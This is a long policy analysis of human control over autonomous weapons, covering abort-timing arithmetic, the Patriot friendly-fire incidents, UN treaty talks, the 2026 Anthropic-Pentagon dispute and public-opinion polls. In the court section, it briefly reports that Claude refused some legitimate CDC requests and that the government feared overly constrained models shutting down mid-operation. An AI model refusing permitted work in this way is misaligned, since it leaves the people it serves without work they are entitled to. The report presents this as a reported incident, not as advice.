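A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second, so if it loses its link 500 metres from the target, it arrives about 18 seconds later. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to notice that something is wrong, decide to abort and press the button, the drone flies about 139 metres in that time. The command would still reach it 361 metres and 13 seconds before impact if the link were working, which leaves plenty of time to turn away, but with the link down the drone doesn't receive the command, however many times the pilot sends it.

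The pilot loses control before the link fails. To get an abort command through before the drone reaches the 500-metre mark, the pilot must notice the problem at least 639 metres out, which is 23 seconds before impact. In that time, someone walking at a normal pace covers about 32 metres, far enough to come round a corner and stand beside the vehicle that the pilot marked when the street was empty.

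At higher speeds even a perfect link does not help. A missile flying at 1,000 km/h covers 500 metres in 1.8 seconds, and the same 5-second reaction uses up almost 1.4 kilometres. In general, the last point at which a person can do anything lies at a distance of

speed × (human reaction time + time the weapon needs to respond).

Ship defence guns leave the crew little time to intervene. The crew can reach the switch and no enemy can jam it, but an incoming missile at the speed of sound crosses the last two kilometres in about six seconds. According to an automatic transcript of a UN meeting in September 2026, Singapore's delegate said that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person would be unlikely to intervene meaningfully while the system is working (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

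A stop button gives an operator no control if the link to the weapon is lost or there is too little time to use it, although the console may look the same. Judging the claim that "an operator can intervene" therefore requires knowing how fast the weapon moves and whether the link will last until the end of the attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators who can stop a weapon may still fail to do so. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, trained crews were at the controls when American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, twice shot down a friendly aircraft, killing three airmen in all.

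On 23 March a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew checked whether the aircraft was friendly and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had neglected false alarms. A day later an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery, and hit it.

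Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person acted. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how this precaution failed on 2 April. One battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as they did. The missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The crew had started the attack without realising it, unlike on 23 March, when a person had approved the wrong target.

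The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the batteries had worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had made nine attacks with ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, Patriot was likely to misidentify at least one, even if such errors were very rare. Petrov faced similar odds, but unlike the Patriot crews, he had a reason to doubt his computer.

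Automatic guns have had accidents too. In February 1991 a defence gun on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and four rounds hit the Missouri. A burst from such a gun can be over before anyone reaches the switch. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise, and nobody stopped it in time. This case often appears in lists of robot accidents, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy because, although early reports blamed the gun's computer, an official inquiry later blamed a broken mechanical part.

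This handful of cases spans several decades, and armed forces don't publish every failure, so the cases can't show how often operators fail to intervene. But the Patriot cases show that a crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft despite having a human approval step, a wired connection and even a recent warning.

### Limits that need no link

If nobody can contact a weapon in flight, its designers and the commander have to decide in advance when it will stop. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, lists most of the available methods. It calls for limits on what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times.

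A time limit restricts how old a weapon's information can be when it acts. But a drone flying at 100 km/h covers almost 17 kilometres in ten minutes, and a street that was empty when the commander checked it can fill with people in one minute. A limit short enough to rule this out may leave the drone too little time to find its target.

An area limit depends on accurate positioning. Most drones rely at least partly on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or imitate, so the same jamming that cuts the link may also make the limit less reliable. Quadrupling the radius of a circular area from 500 metres to 2 kilometres increases its size from about 0.8 to 12.6 square kilometres, which gives a commander 16 times as much ground to check for civilians.

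Limits on the type of target can fail even when the software identifies an object correctly. The drone at the petrol station seems to have found the kind of object that somebody had programmed it to find. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The Red Cross therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. This would exclude buses and petrol stations, but it would not protect a tank crew trying to surrender or a family sheltering next to the tank.

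Norway's delegate argued in September 2026 for a cap on the number of attacks a weapon can make before a person has to authorise more. This would have helped against a fault like the Patriot's, since the system would have stopped after its first mistake until somebody looked into it. A cap does little about drones that destroy themselves in their first attack, because a hundred drones running the same faulty program could still make a hundred mistakes with a limit of one attack each.

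The last method is to make the weapon disarm or destroy itself. The rules on landmines give an idea of how reliable governments expect this to be. Under a 1996 protocol to the convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons, up to 10 percent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up that deactivates the mine, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A drone's timer might be more reliable, but a drone that blows itself up or falls can also hurt people below.

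A designer could also have the drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact. This would be safest for civilians near the target, but an enemy with a jammer could then defeat the weapon. Planners left a destruct signal out of operational nuclear missiles for much the same reason. In Ukraine, engineers added self-guidance to keep jamming from stopping the drone, so neither army has much reason to choose this setting for its attack drones.

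### American and British rules

The current US directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in January 2023, requires a weapon to stop or request further input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. The weapon's controls must also show trained operators its status and give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive also applies the Pentagon's general principles for AI, under which people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

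These rules do not require an operator to be able to call off every attack. The drone in the 18-second example could lose its link and still strike the marked vehicle without breaking the rule on time and area. If it strayed outside those limits while its link was down, it could not receive operator input and would have to stop, which works only if it can detect that it has strayed. Weapons that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision are exempt from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in an urgent case.

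British policy is similar in effect. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", and that this could mean supervision in real time or control through limits that people set beforehand. Britain also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons without any such involvement, and that it did not intend to develop them. At the September 2026 meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate called human mechanisms of control "only one facet" of the controls that compliance with the law may require.

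The ministry promises that people will be involved at a suitable stage, but that stage may be over before the weapon takes off. It does not promise that somebody will be able to stop the machine, as anyone in the British focus groups who wanted that safeguard would notice. The policy is defensible for a gun that has to hit a missile within six seconds, but less so for a slow drone over a town, where a better link or an optical fibre would let a person keep watching.

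### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

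No single state can block a resolution at the UN General Assembly, which voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 a year later for more work on autonomous weapons. The United States supported both resolutions but voted against the next one in 2025. In October 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots again counted broad support in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for more discussion without wanting a treaty. In November, the campaign counted only 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

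#### The draft on human control

The draft of December 2025 required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, governments should, among other measures, ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a government could satisfy this measure with a timer, even if no human could stop the weapon after launch. Human Rights Watch (2026) nevertheless asked governments in September to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon in the text.

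Much of the argument at the experts' last meeting, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, was about what people must be able to do after activation. Ireland proposed that they should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. In response, Singapore's delegate made the remark about air defence and added that constant human control would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway's delegate replied that Ireland's wording did not demand constant control. If the law requires a commander to reassess an attack because circumstances have changed, the commander must be able to apply the new judgement to the weapon at that moment.

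Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a commander who was diligent before the launch has met it, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. Israel's delegate wanted a text that would allow this, with people exercising judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate, and without continuous supervision. The ICRC took a position between them. It agreed that the laws of war do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that they do require people to control its effects in each attack.

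This is a real disagreement about the law, and the ICRC's reading has the advantage of covering weapons that nobody could supervise. A minefield with good fences and a short timer, for example, may have limited effects even though no one can stop it once it is active. But people can control effects in advance only as far as they can foresee them, and the commander may be wrong about what will be in the street in 23 seconds.

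On the Friday evening, the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, had the delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially ending late. They reached agreement on Saturday, as AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text now refers to "control and human judgment", in that order, and people may exercise the control directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that this should not be read as a demand for constant direct control. Pakistan's delegate had objected during the week that the new order, with "human" attached only to "judgment", might suggest that a machine could control itself.

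Some governments thought the group had conceded too much. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama's delegate regretted that some of the practical guidance on applying human control was missing. France's delegate said the subjects that still needed work included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

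According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, and that it covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category. He distinguished such a category from a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation. On that reading, which bears directly on Ukraine, a drone built only to chase the one tank its pilot marked appears to fall outside the definition, although nobody can stop it after the link fails. A drone that looks for any tank in an area is covered, even if an operator can call it off at any time. Basing the definition on who chooses the target makes sense if the worry is about machines deciding to kill, but someone who mainly fears a weapon that nobody can stop would have defined it differently.

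#### What governments wanted

At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. The American delegate praised the progress on the definition and human control, and asked for several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. JURIST reports that in November the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

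India's delegate also wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. China's delegate gave the shortest statement of the major powers, supporting the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. This commits China to very little, since it could later support a treaty or continue discussions without contradicting itself.

The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start in 2027, with two additions to the experts' text: the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its working paper, it said it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not put civilians, wounded soldiers or people trying to surrender at serious risk. It also expected police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of them. Stop Killer Robots (2026) likewise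 asked governments to agree in November to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention.

#### The November conference

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In den Bosch predicted in March that governments would miss that date, ThePrint reported. In August, Guterres and the president of the ICRC renewed their appeal for binding rules and said that "the risks have intensified", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

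Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a main military power, asked the review conference in Geneva to open negotiations on a protocol. The United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate, which was enough to block it because the conference decides by consensus. On 21 November the conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the text is ready.

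The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The Swiss view has some merit, since the group's earlier task was to collect elements and its new one is to write an instrument. But armed forces can keep fielding these weapons while the experts write. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press. In 2028 any one of the 128 parties, including the governments that want the fewest restrictions, will still be able to block a binding text.

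## 2025 and 2026: American polls and the dispute over limits on military AI

The United States helped to block a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but Americans are divided about the weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48 percent of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey opposed their country developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, while 39 percent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent.

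The shift is about as large as the one Brookings found in 2018, when mentioning adversaries added 15 points to support for AI in warfare. In the same survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. If most people expect rivals to build such weapons anyway, 53 percent may be a better estimate than 39 percent of the support a president could count on.

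Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. A question about rivals suits that aim, but Brookings found a similar result, so the partner's interest is less likely to explain the answer. Men, Republicans and older people were more likely to support the weapons. More people expected AI to improve than to worsen the detection of threats and the "safe and efficient use of military weapons", though 20 to 32 percent had no opinion, depending on the military use.

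### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude without restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

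In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to the company, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and barring it from defence work. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense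 Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on either use. Amodei (2026) refused the demand on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He stressed that he believed in using AI to defend democracies and that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

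Anthropic therefore objected to autonomous weapons because of the errors they could make, not on principle, and a better model could remove that objection. It objected to surveillance because it thought AI could let the government learn far more about Americans than existing law had anticipated, a problem that a more capable model would make worse.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

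Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement. The government's lawyers later described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that the ban would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

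### The Pentagon's case

In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the demand a "simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions. His position rests on a serious principle. Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what American forces may do, and an unelected company would be adding its own rules.

The practical argument was that officers who plan an operation around software need to know it will work. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is what they meant, the arrangement would be useless to a commander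 with a few minutes to act. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces uncertain.

The Pentagon feared that an outsider could stop a system that soldiers needed to keep running, which was the opposite of the focus group's fear.

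### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's best argument was that it knew how its own model fails. Language models can act in ways their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when they carry out tasks with little supervision. Amodei told Michael in January that the limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. In a later statement, Anthropic wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

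The word "lawful" would not have ruled out autonomous weapons either. The Pentagon's own directive permits them after a senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. If so, the restrictions would have limited it little in the short term. But the next secretary could have different intentions, which is a reason for the company to want a written commitment and for the Pentagon to resist giving one.

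The dispute made the restriction on autonomous warfare seem stronger than it was. The restriction was a contract clause that Anthropic could not enforce through the software. Anthropic also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so the safeguard depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. The clause covered only the decision to use Claude in an autonomous weapon, so it would not have helped anyone stop a weapon that was already attacking.

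### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. The laws sound alike, but a few differences in wording turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
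| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation remains in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Michael's memorandum had warned of hidden "backdoors", but nobody challenged the evidence that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. A delivered model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also thought that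 officials who truly feared sabotage would not have kept discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority saw a risk in the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's answer to the point about backdoors, which was that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber" and would need new versions trained by Anthropic. The court saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said that under the 2018 law the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

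Hegseth had warned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, and Katsas also called this a deeply sobering prospect, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence that this would happen was thin, because it came from two incidents and Claude did not stop working during a military operation in either. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Katsas thought this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would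 perform as needed, but Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the law, and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

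Both rulings can stand, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Neither court had to decide whether an AI model is reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The appeals court deferred to the Pentagon's judgement of risk. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but not that it may punish one for speaking out.

### Other companies and the position in December 2026

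On 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater", and Anthropic later published an apology for the message. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records obtained through a lawsuit to show how closely the military works with those three companies and Anthropic.

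Hegseth's January order requires new contracts to allow "any lawful use", so a company that wanted firmer limits would need an exception or some other safeguard. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services.

The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, September 2026). The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon finish moving this work and keep Claude out of defence contracts, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted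 in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic entered December with one designation set aside and the other still in force.

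### AI and the strikes on Iran

American strikes on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Newspapers soon reported that the armed forces were using AI, including Claude, to help find and rank targets there. The reports are plausible, because the order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and Anthropic wrote the following week that it was proud to have supported "frontline warfighters" with intelligence analysis and operational planning. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly to avoid managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

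The company's statement and the court rulings establish that the Pentagon used Claude for military work and that the dispute continued into a war, but not which targets in Iran an AI system suggested, how carefully people checked them, or whether a software error killed anyone. They also are not evidence that an AI system attacked by itself.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if automation bias made that approval a poor safeguard. The dispute was about autonomous warfare, which the Pentagon said it did not intend, but the more immediate risk may come from target-proposing software, which both sides accepted.

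### Two polls with interested sponsors

Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and the day before Amodei refused it. The polling company prepared its *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies.

| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
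|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | 75% | 77% | 73% |
| Very concerned about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement | 54% | 63% | 49% |
| Very concerned about AI errors in high-stakes military situations "with no human to intervene" | 54% | 61% | 51% |
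| Research AI-controlled weapons but do not deploy them | 49% | 54% | 44% |
| Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 16% | 35% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | 53% | 58% | 43% |

A majority of Americans told Morning Consult they were very concerned about AI making military errors with no human to intervene, which comes close to the British focus group's fear. But the poll covered six dangers, including misinformation and online spying, and between 53 and 56 percent were very concerned about each. It therefore does not show that people fear an unstoppable military error more than other uses of AI. Some respondents may have been uneasy about AI in general and chosen the strongest answer each time.

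Gallup found 39 percent in favour of developing autonomous weapons, while 21 percent in Morning Consult's poll wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled ones. Much of the gap may be due to the choice of answers, because Morning Consult offered research without deployment as a middle option. Some of those in favour in Gallup's poll may want their country to hold the weapons in reserve. In another Morning Consult question, 71 percent agreed that the United States should research and develop them even without deploying them, but the question included two good reasons to agree, "to understand the technology" and to defend against enemies. When Republicans had to choose, 48 percent said the country must develop the weapons to stay ahead, and 34 percent wanted a ban because the weapons were too dangerous and unethical.

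In ITIF's poll, 53 percent said that companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 percent said that companies should have to give the military full access. The question combined the two uses that Anthropic refused, so the result doesn't show how many people would support a limit on weapons alone.

Opinion about the dispute itself was much less settled. Only 12 percent had heard a lot about it, and 56 percent had heard little or nothing. Among those who knew of it, 50 percent thought that penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35 percent thought it necessary for national security. Republicans in that group leaned the other way, with 44 percent calling it necessary and 39 percent calling it overreach. In its summary, Morning Consult also reports figures of 47 percent for overreach and 29 percent for necessary, probably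 for the whole sample, though it does not specify this. When the poll was taken, the government had threatened penalties but not yet imposed any.

Rocco (2026), in *New Poll*, reports a second Morning Consult survey, which polled 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March, just after the designation. Seventy-five percent agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgement "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". Seventy-six percent were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance.

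The poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for limits on AI. Its president, Brad Carson, had just joined other former defence and intelligence officials in asking Congress to investigate the designation. The wording also favours agreement, since the only alternative it mentions is leaving the decision entirely to a machine. Someone who wants a person to approve every strike could agree with the statement, as could someone who only wants a commander to set limits before launch. The poll is good evidence that few Americans want to remove human judgement entirely, but it provides little evidence of how much human judgement they want.

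### Fear of the machine and fear of its users

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52 percent of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question was not about weapons. Quinnipiac ran the poll with its own schools of business and computing, so no party to the dispute paid for it.

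In the same poll, 73 percent were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about the machines or their human users, so someone who chose the users may fear the machines nearly as much.

Keeping a human in control seems to answer only part of the fear. An abort command helps if a machine chooses the wrong target, but not if the person who controls the command wants that target destroyed. The remark from the British focus group included both dangers, and Anthropic's two exceptions roughly correspond to them. Mass surveillance is something a government does with AI, while an autonomous weapon makes a lethal decision itself, though people still choose to send it.

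CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, likewise found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Its headline result was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings concern AI in general and do not show what people think of its military uses.

The polls found support for company limits on the use of AI but little trust in AI companies. In Morning Consult's poll, 67 percent said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. Only 14 percent trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, the same share as for the military, while 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent wanted independent safety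 standards.

### Did public opinion change any decision?

The Pentagon went ahead with the designation although more people in ITIF's poll called it overreach than called it necessary. Few people were following the dispute, and the administration's own voters were more sympathetic, so the decision does not prove that officials ignored the public. Democrats opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply by 57 to 28 percent, but Republicans supported it by 54 to 29 percent, so a president who looked mainly to his own party would have had little reason to back down.

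There is better evidence that publicity hardened the Pentagon's position. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "public relations" and its conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had become unacceptable. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The D.C. Circuit held instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Even if Lin is right, officials were reacting to a company's criticism, not to public opinion.

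Anthropic does not appear to have followed the polls either. It had defended the same two limits in private since the autumn, citing the reliability of its models and its own values. Public sympathy may have made the refusal easier, and customers or employees may have rewarded it, but these are inferences. The financial cost is better documented. The company told the courts that it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business.

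Carson and the other former officials asked Congress to investigate, and his organisation published its poll the following week to support the case for limits. The advocates were trying to use public opinion to put pressure on lawmakers, but this does not show that any lawmaker changed course because of it.

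## 2026: international evidence on what makes people accept or reject military AI

The American polls asked mainly about autonomous weapons, but someone who rejects those may still welcome software that analyses satellite images. In early 2026 Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues, asking about both of these uses and four others. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

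All respondents were adult internet users from online panels, with quotas for age, sex and region. Ipsos removed 1,629 people who rushed, gave the same answer throughout or failed attention checks. The interviews ran from 28 January to 2 March, so a few of the last answers may reflect the Pentagon's break with Anthropic or the first strikes on Iran. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to claim they had predicted a surprising result.

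### Six uses of military AI

People rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the six uses contribute directly to killing. The table shows the average of the nine country means and the figures for three of the countries.

| What the AI does | How the researchers classify it | Nine countries | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
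| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
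| Suggests attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention" | Lethal, autonomous | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The autonomous weapon scored lowest in every country. On average, people rated it 0.42 points below software that only suggests attacks. Among the non-lethal uses, they rated the autonomous drones 0.06 points below the software that recommends evacuation routes, and in Italy, Spain, Taiwan and China they slightly preferred the drones. People seem to object much less to a machine acting alone when its task isn't lethal.

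The comparison is imperfect because the question about the drones does not specify whether a person supervises them. The question about the autonomous weapon includes the words "without human intervention", which may partly explain its low score.

People found software that picks out targets for air strikes almost as acceptable as the jamming drones. The British focus groups had left open what people would think of such software, and the British average of 4.67 suggests mild acceptance. But the question does not specify how long anyone would spend checking each target, so people may have pictured a careful analyst.

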